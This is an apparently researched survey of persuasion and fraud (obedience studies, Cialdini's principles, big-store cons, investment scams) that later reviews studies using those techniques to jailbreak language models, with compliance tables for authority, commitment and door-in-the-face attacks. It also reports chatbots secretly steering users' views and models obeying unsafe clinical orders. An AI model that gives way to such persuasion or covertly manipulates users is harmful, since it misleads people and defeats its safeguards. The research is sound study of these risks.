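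Critics have questioned what Milgram's 65% means. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found an overall rate of 43.6%. Only 56% of Milgram's participants said afterwards that they had fully believed the shocks were painful. Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed his unpublished records and found that those who believed this were more likely to stop, so the 65% probably overstates people's willingness to hurt someone. The effect doesn't seem to be limited to the 1960s, however. Burger (2009) stopped the experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% of his participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version.

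Psychologists also disagree about why people continued. Milgram thought they had handed responsibility to the experimenter. Haslam and Reicher argue that they were cooperating with a project they considered worthwhile. Burger's results fit Haslam and Reicher's explanation better, because every participant who heard the experimenter's last prompt, that they had no choice, refused to continue. If Haslam and Reicher are right, a false police officer may get further by asking for help with an investigation than by giving orders.

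### Cialdini's principles

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist, spent time among salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers to learn how they get people to agree. In *Influence* (1984), he combined what he saw with laboratory results and proposed six principles of persuasion. He added a seventh, unity, in 2016.

| Principle | What it means | A fraud that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | People feel obliged to return a favour | A new friend gives free trading tips, then asks for a deposit |
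| Commitment and consistency | People who have taken a small step tend to take a larger one in the same direction | A fake trading site accepts a tiny first payment |
| Social proof | People copy what others seem to be doing | Accomplices post their "profits" in a chat group |
| Liking | People agree more readily with those they like | Romance fraud |
| Authority | People defer to apparent experts and officials | A caller claims to be from the tax office |
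| Scarcity | People want what may soon be unavailable | An "investment round" closes tonight |
| Unity | People trust members of their own group | A swindler recruits investors through their church |

Some of these effects are large in individual experiments. Freedman and Fraser (1966) phoned Californian housewives and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes listing the household products. When this was the first request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. This is called the foot-in-the-door technique, and the paper that introduced the Crescendo jailbreak compares the two methods. But when Beaman and colleagues (1983) combined the later studies, they found only a weak average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect.

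Oliveira and colleagues (2017) tested the principles by sending fake emails to 158 people over 21 days. About 43% clicked on at least one link. Younger people responded more to scarcity and older people more to reciprocity, so a principle's effect seems to depend on the target. The principles also overlap, and most frauds use several at once. Finding authority and scarcity in a successful fraud doesn't show which of them persuaded the victim, or whether either did.

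### Assuming that people are honest

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, proposed in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) that people normally take a message as honest without considering whether it is a lie, unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to deceive or a contradiction with known facts. Levine considers this sensible because most messages are honest. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) found that 60% reported telling no lies in the previous day, while about 5% told nearly half of the lies.

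People are also poor at spotting lies when asked to look for them. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges, who correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how many of the statements are honest:

accuracy = 0.61*h* + 0.47(1 − *h*)

where *h* is the honest share. With equal numbers of truths and lies, accuracy is 54%. If 90% of the statements are honest, it rises to about 60%, but someone who simply believed everything would be right 90% of the time. The same trusting person would be wrong about every lie a fraudster told.

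Chris Street (2015) disputes that trust is a default. He argues that people who lack good clues make an informed guess, based on their experience that most people tell the truth, and that they guess someone is lying in settings where lying is common. The laboratory results can't easily settle this, because asking participants whether someone is lying already makes them consider the possibility, and because the stakes are usually low. On either account, a fraudster does best by making the encounter look like one where people are normally honest.

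### The big store

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026) that people judge a situation by what they see and hear, who is making a request, and what is appropriate in the circumstances. They say successful frauds are often slow, because the fraudster needs time to alter these judgements.

In the "big store" con of the early twentieth century, a gang built a whole false business for the purpose. David Maurer, a linguist who interviewed con men, described the method in *The Big Con* (1940). One version, the wire, took place in a fake betting shop:

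1. A gang member befriended a well-off traveller and introduced him to a second man, who posed as a telegraph official.
2. The "official" explained that he could delay racing results for a few minutes, long enough to bet on a horse that had already won.
3. They took the traveller to a betting shop with a cashier, a results board and a crowd of customers, all of them accomplices. He placed a small bet and won.
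4. The gang found out how much money he could raise and sent him home to get it.
5. He placed the large bet and lost it through an apparent misunderstanding, for example by backing a horse to win when the tip was that it would come second.
6. The gang got him out of town, often by staging a quarrel or a police raid.

By the time of the large bet, the traveller had seen the shop, watched other people bet and collected his own winnings, so he had good reasons to believe in the scheme. He also thought he was cheating a bookmaker, which made going to the police awkward. In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1952) described how a gang member might stay behind to help the victim accept the loss quietly. Maurer's account depends largely on what con men told him, and they may have exaggerated their skill.

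### The police officer on the phone

From about 1994 to 2004, a man phoned fast-food restaurants and shops across the United States, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. Police learned of more than 70 such calls in 30 states. The best-documented call, to a restaurant in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004, lasted more than three hours.

The caller gave an assistant manager a vague description of a young woman suspected of theft, and the manager supplied the suspect herself by thinking of an 18-year-old employee who fitted it. The caller said no officers were free to come, which gave the manager a reason to do the search, and claimed to have a more senior manager on another line. He then had the manager take the employee to an office, make her undress and put her clothes in a car, with each instruction going a little further than the last.

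When the manager had to return to the counter, the caller told her to bring in someone she trusted. A cook refused to do what the caller asked but left without intervening. The manager's fiancé then followed the caller's instructions for two hours and sexually assaulted the employee. The call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part and the manager phoned her superior, who had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer. Police later arrested a suspect, but a jury acquitted him in 2006.

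Unlike the big-store gang, the caller had no staged setting. He relied on the managers' idea of how a police investigation works, and kept them on the phone so that he was their main source of information. The deception failed when the manager checked the story with someone the caller didn't control. Nobody knows how many managers hung up on him, so the reported calls can't be used to calculate a success rate to compare with the 21% obedience rate Milgram found when orders were given by phone.

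### A friend with an investment tip

The most expensive modern fraud combines a slowly built friendship with an online version of the big store. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes the usual sequence. The fraudster makes contact by text message, on social media or on a dating app and soon moves the conversation to a private messaging service. The victim often joins a group of supposed investment experts, then sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits, and the fraudsters offer loans to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudsters demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Some victims lose more to people who offer to recover the first loss.

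The fake platform serves the same purpose as the betting shop, and the invented profits serve the same purpose as the first winning bet. The victim can also discuss any doubts with the supposed friend, who is the fraudster. Many of the people who write the messages are victims too. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these operations, using trafficked people as forced labour.

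### What fraud costs, and how often people click

Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this kind of cryptocurrency fraud in 2025. Reported losses from all internet crime were $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024, from just over a million complaints. For each type of crime, dividing the losses reported to the FBI by the number of complaints gives a rough estimate of the loss per victim.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
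|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | about $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | about $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | about $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | about $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | about $24,600 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | about $1,100 |

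In business email compromise, the fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, or takes over their account, to get a company to send money. Phishing means sending messages that imitate a trusted organisation to collect passwords or card details. It leads to the most complaints, but the average loss is small, partly because many people report messages that cost them nothing. Some of the larger frauds begin with a phishing email.

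The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion and impostors took more than $3.5 billion. According to the FTC, some of the costliest impostor scams begin with a false security alert that persuades people to move their savings to "protect" them. The two agencies' totals may count some of the same losses, so they can't simply be added together. Both also leave out the losses of the many victims who never report. *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, in The Spokesman-Review, reports an FTC estimate that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion.

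Unlike these figures, field trials in which researchers send harmless phishing emails can measure what share of attempts succeed, although clicking a link is a much smaller mistake than handing over a fortune. Jagatic and colleagues (2007) sent Indiana University students an email with a link to a page that asked for their password. The share who entered it was 16% when the email seemed to come from a stranger and 72% when it seemed to come from a friend, whose name the researchers had found on social networks.

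How often employees fall for phishing depends on the message and on how many they receive. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated attacks to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Fewer than 2% clicked the link in the least effective message, which asked them to update an email password, but about 31% clicked the link in one about a change to the holiday policy. More than half clicked at least once. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) found that 32% of more than 14,000 employees at another organisation clicked at least once in 15 months. Repeated phishing attempts, like repeated jailbreak attempts, can succeed against a large share of targets even when each attempt rarely works.

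### An algorithm that steers choices

Fraudsters improve their methods by trial and error, whereas GCG and similar attacks use a computer to search for the best input. The closest human equivalent is an experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Training an algorithm on people directly would have taken far too many games, so they first trained a small neural network to predict how people play. This simulated player served the same purpose as a surrogate model. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate the simulated player, and tested the adversary on real people.

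In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw after each choice whether they had earned a reward. The adversary set in advance which squares would give a reward on each round. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so neither was better overall, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them. The 157 participants chose that square 70% of the time.

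The adversary first rewarded the target square until people settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when people were unlikely to choose that square, so people rarely saw those rewards. If someone did choose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

These tactics did not transfer well. The researchers also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and the algorithm chose the target 73% of the time. When they tested the algorithm against the adversary developed for people, it chose the target 55% of the time. Simulated people chose the target 58% of the time against the adversary trained on the algorithm, compared with 76% against the one developed for people. The 55% and 58% rates are both close to the 50% expected without a preference, so an attack optimised for one kind of learner may have little effect on another.

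In a second game, people had to press a key for common symbols but not for rare ones. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, which increased the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials.

The last game resembles an investment fraud. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible as the trustee. It returned a lot at first, especially to cautious investors, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Con men also let their victims win early. The adversary learned this tactic by maximizing its earnings, without any instruction to build trust first.

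Another adversary, trained by the same method to equalise the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them than the profit-seeking adversary or random repayments did. Participants in all three games played for cents, in a very simple setting where the adversary controlled what they saw and earned. The experiment therefore shows that a computer can learn to exploit people's habits, but not how well this would work in conversation.

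### Machines against professional persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system that argued for it. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table gives the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

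| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and seen what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. They matched it only when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait about 90 seconds, as a person would, instead of sending nearly 300 words in under a second.

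The volume of information seems to explain most of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across all groups, the number of claims strongly predicted the change in opinion, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. This fits Levine's account of trust, and it would help a fraudster, who can invent as many claims as needed.

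The AI also persuaded people to give money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity after a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a fundraiser from a firm that had worked for that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

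Earlier in the year, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI systems also changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. In all these experiments, participants had agreed to have the conversation.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations.

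One reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it, 40% of the people in the stealth group never saw a mention. If the chatbot had no effect on them, it moved the other 60% by about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Its hidden arguments were also brief. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, the effect was 0.17 standard deviations. Hidden persuasion can therefore work once people are discussing the subject. Fraudsters can choose the subject, so their main difficulty is getting a stranger to start and keep talking.

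### AI-written phishing and AI-run romance

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, used language models to run an entire small phishing campaign. The models searched the web for information about each of 101 participants and wrote them personal emails. Fifty-four per cent of recipients clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary mass email. The rate was 56% when a person checked and improved the AI's work. With only about 25 people in each group, the trial was too small to detect a modest difference between the AI and the experts. The larger change is that automation makes it practical to research every target, which was previously too slow.

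Investment fraud needs weeks of friendly conversation. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance-based investment scams and concluded that 87% of the work consists of routine conversation that a language model could do. In a blinded trial, 22 participants chatted for a week with both a human operator and an AI. They reported more trust in the AI, and 46% (about ten people) complied with the AI's request at the end, compared with 18% (about four) for the human's. The request was harmless, so the trial measured trust between strangers rather than willingness to hand over savings.

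Criminals already use AI tools, though it is hard to tell how much difference they make. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of all reported losses, but victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote to them.

### What protects people

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant could keep people suspicious during a fraudulent phone call. The researchers started with 571 Korean cases in which callers had posed as prosecutors, and trained a small language model to recognise the stages of such calls and predict what the caller would say next. Then 98 participants listened to a simulated call and rated their suspicion at five stages. One group saw the assistant's predictions throughout, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third had no help.

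| Stage of the call | Assistant | Single warning | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller introduces a false case | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 |
| The caller links the listener to it | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| The caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| The caller asks for financial information | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 |
| The caller announces a summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 |

The groups differed by a statistically significant amount only at the last two stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that the assistant worked better than a single warning, because across the whole call the warning group did not differ significantly from the group without help. But after the warning appeared, that group was almost as suspicious as the group with the assistant. The results support giving a warning when the caller asks for something, but they don't establish whether the running predictions add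 much. The researchers had also told all participants that the caller might be a fraudster, which real victims aren't told, and they measured suspicion rather than whether anyone would have paid.

Ordinary training has a poor record. In the hospital trial, trained employees failed only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Lain and colleagues found that showing training material to people who had just clicked didn't make them more resistant. Warnings on suspicious emails did help. A button for reporting them also helped, because a few alert employees could protect the rest.

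Contact with someone outside the deception often ends it. Most of Milgram's participants stopped when two others refused, and the restaurant manager discovered the hoax by phoning her superior. When Park and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had uncovered a lie, the students mostly mentioned other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly ever the liar's behaviour at the time. Organisations can make such checks routine by requiring a second person's approval for a payment, or a call to a number already on file. A person dealing alone with a convincing online friend has no such procedure. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents contact people who appear to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency fraud, many of whom don't yet know it. The FBI estimates that this has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

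## 2024 to 2025: human persuasion techniques tried on language models

Techniques that persuade people can also get language models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, although the effect varies greatly with the model and the wording. Early research on jailbreaks gave little reason to look for this, because GCG treats a model as a mathematical function and most handwritten jailbreaks rely on it to follow odd instructions. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that both approaches overlook ordinary users, who talk to chatbots much as they talk to people. One of their examples was the "grandma exploit", a trick shared on Reddit that used an emotional appeal to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot.

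### Persuasive paraphrases

Zeng and colleagues compiled 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and related fields, including expert endorsement, compliments, storytelling and threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any technique they named. The training set contained only 120 rewrites, all of the same request, but the fine-tuned model could also rewrite requests on other subjects.

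In a first test, GPT-3.5 received 33,600 rewrites of 42 requests that covered 14 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests, but logical argument and endorsement by an authority each succeeded more than 60% of the time for some kinds of request. Threats were generally less effective. The best technique depended on the subject. Logical argument worked better for unauthorised legal advice than for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions worked better for political campaigning.

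A second test tried each of the 40 techniques up to three times on each of 50 requests, for a maximum of 120 prompts per request. At least one prompt succeeded for 88% of requests to GPT-4, 86% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 68% of requests to Llama 2-7B. PAIR, with a similar number of prompts, reached 54%, 42% and 30%. No persuasive paraphrase succeeded against either of two early Claude models.

Zeng and colleagues suggested that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion because they understand it better. The evidence is thin. The difference between 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5 is a single request out of 50, and after ten passes through the techniques, the attacks had succeeded slightly more often on GPT-3.5, at 94% against 92%. The attacks also failed completely on Claude, which shows that a capable model need not be vulnerable.

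It is also unclear how much of the success was due to persuasion. The researchers compared their paraphrases with the plain requests and with other attacks, but not with neutral paraphrases of the same length. Some paraphrases also asked for less than the plain requests did. One published example, an emotional passage about the victims of homemade explosives, ended by asking only for a high-level description of the chemistry.

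### "Call Me A Jerk"

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), including Robert Cialdini, tested Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked the model to call the user a jerk and to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, two requests it often refused. They used matched control prompts to isolate the effect of persuasion.

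For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone. In the authority prompt, for example, the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the same promise came from a man who knew nothing about AI. In the commitment prompt, the user first asked for something milder (a gentler insult or the synthesis of vanillin, a flavouring) and made the real request after the model complied. The researchers ran 28,000 conversations, 1,000 for each of the 28 prompts, and used a language model to judge whether each answer complied.

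| Principle | Insult: control | Insult: persuasive | Lidocaine: control | Lidocaine: persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |
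| Average | 28.1% | 67.4% | 38.5% | 76.5% |

Persuasion raised overall compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Every principle helped, except for liking in the lidocaine request, where the control had already succeeded almost every time.

Across the control prompts, compliance with the same lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, depending on the supposedly neutral text around it. The control prompt for social proof stated that only 8% of other language models had agreed to insult the user. That should discourage a model that follows the crowd, yet GPT-4o mini complied 90.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the bare request. Something else in the prompt, perhaps the statement that the user was conducting a study, made far more difference than social proof did.

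Meincke and colleagues also tried three other insults and two other drugs. Across these 70,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 39 in the main experiment. Commitment was the most reliable principle, but the ranking of the others varied by request.

The effect was much weaker on GPT-4o, a larger model. In 12 of 49 combinations of principle and request, GPT-4o complied every time even with the control prompt, and in another 10 it never complied with either prompt. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. The researchers warn that small changes in wording might alter the results and that their experiment doesn't show which principle is strongest.

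### The same principles on newer models

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are smaller models in their companies' ranges and reason before they answer. The researchers asked for the synthesis of six regulated substances, chosen because the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

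| Principle | Control | Persuasive | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed a gain, and 19 of the gains were statistically significant. Without commitment, the average gain falls from 16 points to about 12.

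The overall gain was less than half of that in the 2025 experiment, but the models' ability to reason may not explain the difference, because the requests, prompts and scoring had all changed too. The written reasoning sometimes described the tactic, for example as an attempt to flatter the model. Because of how the substances were selected, the results apply to borderline requests. A persuasive prompt may have no effect on a request that a model always refuses.

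Some of these control prompts were much closer to the persuasive ones than the controls were in 2025. The test of unity asked the model to imagine being a chemistry student whose sister, or a stranger, asks for the synthesis. Only a few words differed between the two versions, so the relationship probably affected the answer. A request from a sister may have made a harmless purpose seem more likely, so the result doesn't have to mean that the model felt or simulated loyalty.

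### Models asked to judge a scam

In the experiments so far, persuasive text had to overcome a refusal. In *Can LLMs be Scammed?*, Sehwag, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would accept a fraudulent offer, which involves no prohibited request. They wrote 37 scenarios based on recent news reports, using a classification of financial fraud from the investor education foundation of FINRA, which regulates American brokers. In one, the reader finds two concert tickets on Craigslist for $1,200, payable through an app. The model had to say whether it would buy them and then explain why.

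The researchers also made four versions of each scenario, describing the reader as an ideal target for that scam, someone with friends to consult, someone who knows about finance, or someone who has recently learned about scams. GPT-4 wrote six more versions, each based on one of Cialdini's original principles. The table gives the share of answers that accepted the offer. Llama 2 often gave no usable answer, so its column also shows how many scenarios it answered.

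| Version of the scenarios | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 22% | 9% | 3% of 33 |
| Ideal target | 9% | 19% | 7% of 28 |
| Has friends to consult | 7% | 17% | 12% of 26 |
| Knows about finance | 6% | 9% | 4% of 24 |
| Aware of scams | 3% | 3% | 0% of 7 |
| Liking | 27% | 26% | 21% of 14 |
| Reciprocity | 27% | 18% | 12% of 25 |
| Social proof | 24% | 21% | 6% of 18 |
| Consistency | 27% | 15% | 25% of 24 |
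| Authority | 22% | 23% | 0% of 15 |
| Scarcity | 19% | 9% | 0% of 16 |

Every model had its lowest acceptance rate when the description made the reader aware of scams, although for Llama 2 this rests on only seven answers. Describing the reader as knowledgeable about finance helped little. GPT-3.5 accepted fewer offers with that description, but its rate fell almost as far when the reader was described as an ideal target, so financial knowledge was probably not the cause. All three models were less likely to recommend checking the facts when the reader knew about finance. Sehwag and colleagues point out that many of the scams, such as those involving home repairs or medical treatments, don't depend on financial knowledge.

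Liking, reciprocity, social proof and consistency raised acceptance for all three models. Liking increased the number of offers GPT-4 accepted from three to nine, while no principle added more than two for GPT-3.5. Scarcity didn't raise acceptance for any model, and the explanations often described urgency as a warning sign.

The persuasive versions changed more than the tone. The social proof version of the ticket offer added screenshots from satisfied buyers and photographs of the seller at concerts. Fraudsters can fake screenshots and photographs, but these are still some evidence that the seller is genuine, so accepting more offers isn't necessarily irrational. The experiment also had no human participants, and accepting an offer in a written scenario is much easier than sending money.

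### A different ranking for each model

In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) tested the seven principles of persuasion on six open models. A separate language model without refusal training rewrote 520 harmful requests using each principle. The ranking of the principles by effectiveness differed between the models tested. If those models had learned a general human response to persuasion, the same principles might be expected to work best on all of them.

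Scarcity produced the most harmful answers from Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Authority was the most effective principle on Gemma 3 and Phi-4, small models from Google and Microsoft, but the least effective on Llama 3. Unity was the most effective on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Reciprocity was the least effective on five of the six models, consistent with its small effect in the 2026 experiment. In the scam scenarios, by contrast, scarcity was the least effective principle, even on an earlier Llama model. A deadline can apparently help a jailbreak but also make an offer look suspicious.

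The rankings may partly reflect how well the rewriting model expressed each principle. The success rates before and after rewriting are also hard to compare, because each request was tried once in its original form and seven times after rewriting. The last column of the table shows the highest success rate that seven attempts with the original wording could reach, which would happen only if every request were equally hard.

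| Model | Original request, one attempt | Any of seven persuasive versions | Maximum for seven attempts with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5% |

Rewriting clearly helped for Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. For the other three, repetition alone could in principle explain the whole gain, though its effect would probably fall short of the theoretical maximum because some requests are harder than others. The judge was also lenient. It rated 20% of Llama 3's answers to the original requests as harmful, but the model's average score on a stricter scale from 0 to 1 was 0.019.

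Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also tried logical argument, which was the most effective technique in the 2024 study and is not one of Cialdini's principles. It had a higher success rate than the seven principles together on four of the six models. The principles may therefore be no more effective on models than a plausible-sounding reason.

### Orders from a superior

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, adapted the pressures in Milgram's obedience experiments to hospital decisions. They gave 20 models multiple-choice questions in which someone requested an unsafe action, such as cancelling a patient's follow-up blood tests to save work. In some versions a superior gave the order. Others included claims that the matter was urgent, that colleagues had already complied, or that someone else would take responsibility.

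Without any added pressure, the models chose an unsafe action 14.3% of the time. An order from a superior, the most effective pressure, raised this to 16.0%. A one-sentence reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 8.3% without pressure and 9.6% with the order. The ranking of pressures was consistent, and with about ten million answers even a small difference is statistically reliable. But the models chose unsafe actions almost as often without any appeal to authority. In Milgram's experiments, by contrast, far fewer people obeyed when the experimenter gave his orders by phone.

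Omar and colleagues didn't test clinicians on the same cases, so their rates can't show whether models are more obedient than people. Across the experiments, the name of a persuasion principle predicts little about the size of its effect. An appeal to authority added about 90 points in the 2025 lidocaine test, 10 in the 2026 replication and fewer than 2 in the hospital questions.

### Asking for too much first

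People who have just refused a large request are more likely to agree to a smaller one. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. In the original experiment by Cialdini and colleagues (1975), it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%, although later studies found a much smaller average effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine models in August 2026.

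The small request was to say which member of a group of institutions deserved a particular criticism, an opinion that models often decline to give. The large request was to rank every member, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan ran each of 60 pairs of requests ten times. In another condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question about the same group.

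| Model | Small request alone | After refusing the large request | After a harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | 11.5% |
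| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | 3.7% |

The technique worked on four of the five Claude models and backfired on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small changes for the other two models were not statistically significant. The technique worked on Opus 5 but backfired on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the two models complied with the small request alone about equally often.

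One part of the human effect appeared in every model: each complied more with a request after refusing a larger version of it than after refusing an unrelated request. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points. Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy it has just expressed. A model that has declined to present a ranking as objective fact can still offer a single opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has declined to write harmful instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter version.

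The results of a further test fit this explanation. It used requests from public benchmarks, and most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. The technique did not significantly raise compliance on any of the six models, and it lowered compliance on Opus 5 by 13.3 points. Changing what the request asked for had a far larger effect. Jordan used a language model to turn 265 refused requests into requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them every time. A persuasive paraphrase that also softens the request, like the one about explosives, may therefore succeed because of the softening.

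### Imitation or unfamiliar wording

Meincke and colleagues think models respond to persuasion because they imitate the people in their training text. In many passages of that text, someone cites an expert, does a favour or appeals to family, and the other person then agrees, so these cues would make a model more likely to respond with agreement. Training on human feedback may strengthen this tendency, because raters prefer polite and cooperative answers. The researchers call such behaviour "parahuman", meaning it resembles human behaviour without requiring human feelings.

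Another explanation is mismatched generalisation. If refusal training uses mostly blunt requests, a long, polite request may differ too much from the training examples to trigger a refusal. In that case, other unfamiliar wording would work just as well. Xu and colleagues propose a third explanation, that such attacks exploit models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions.

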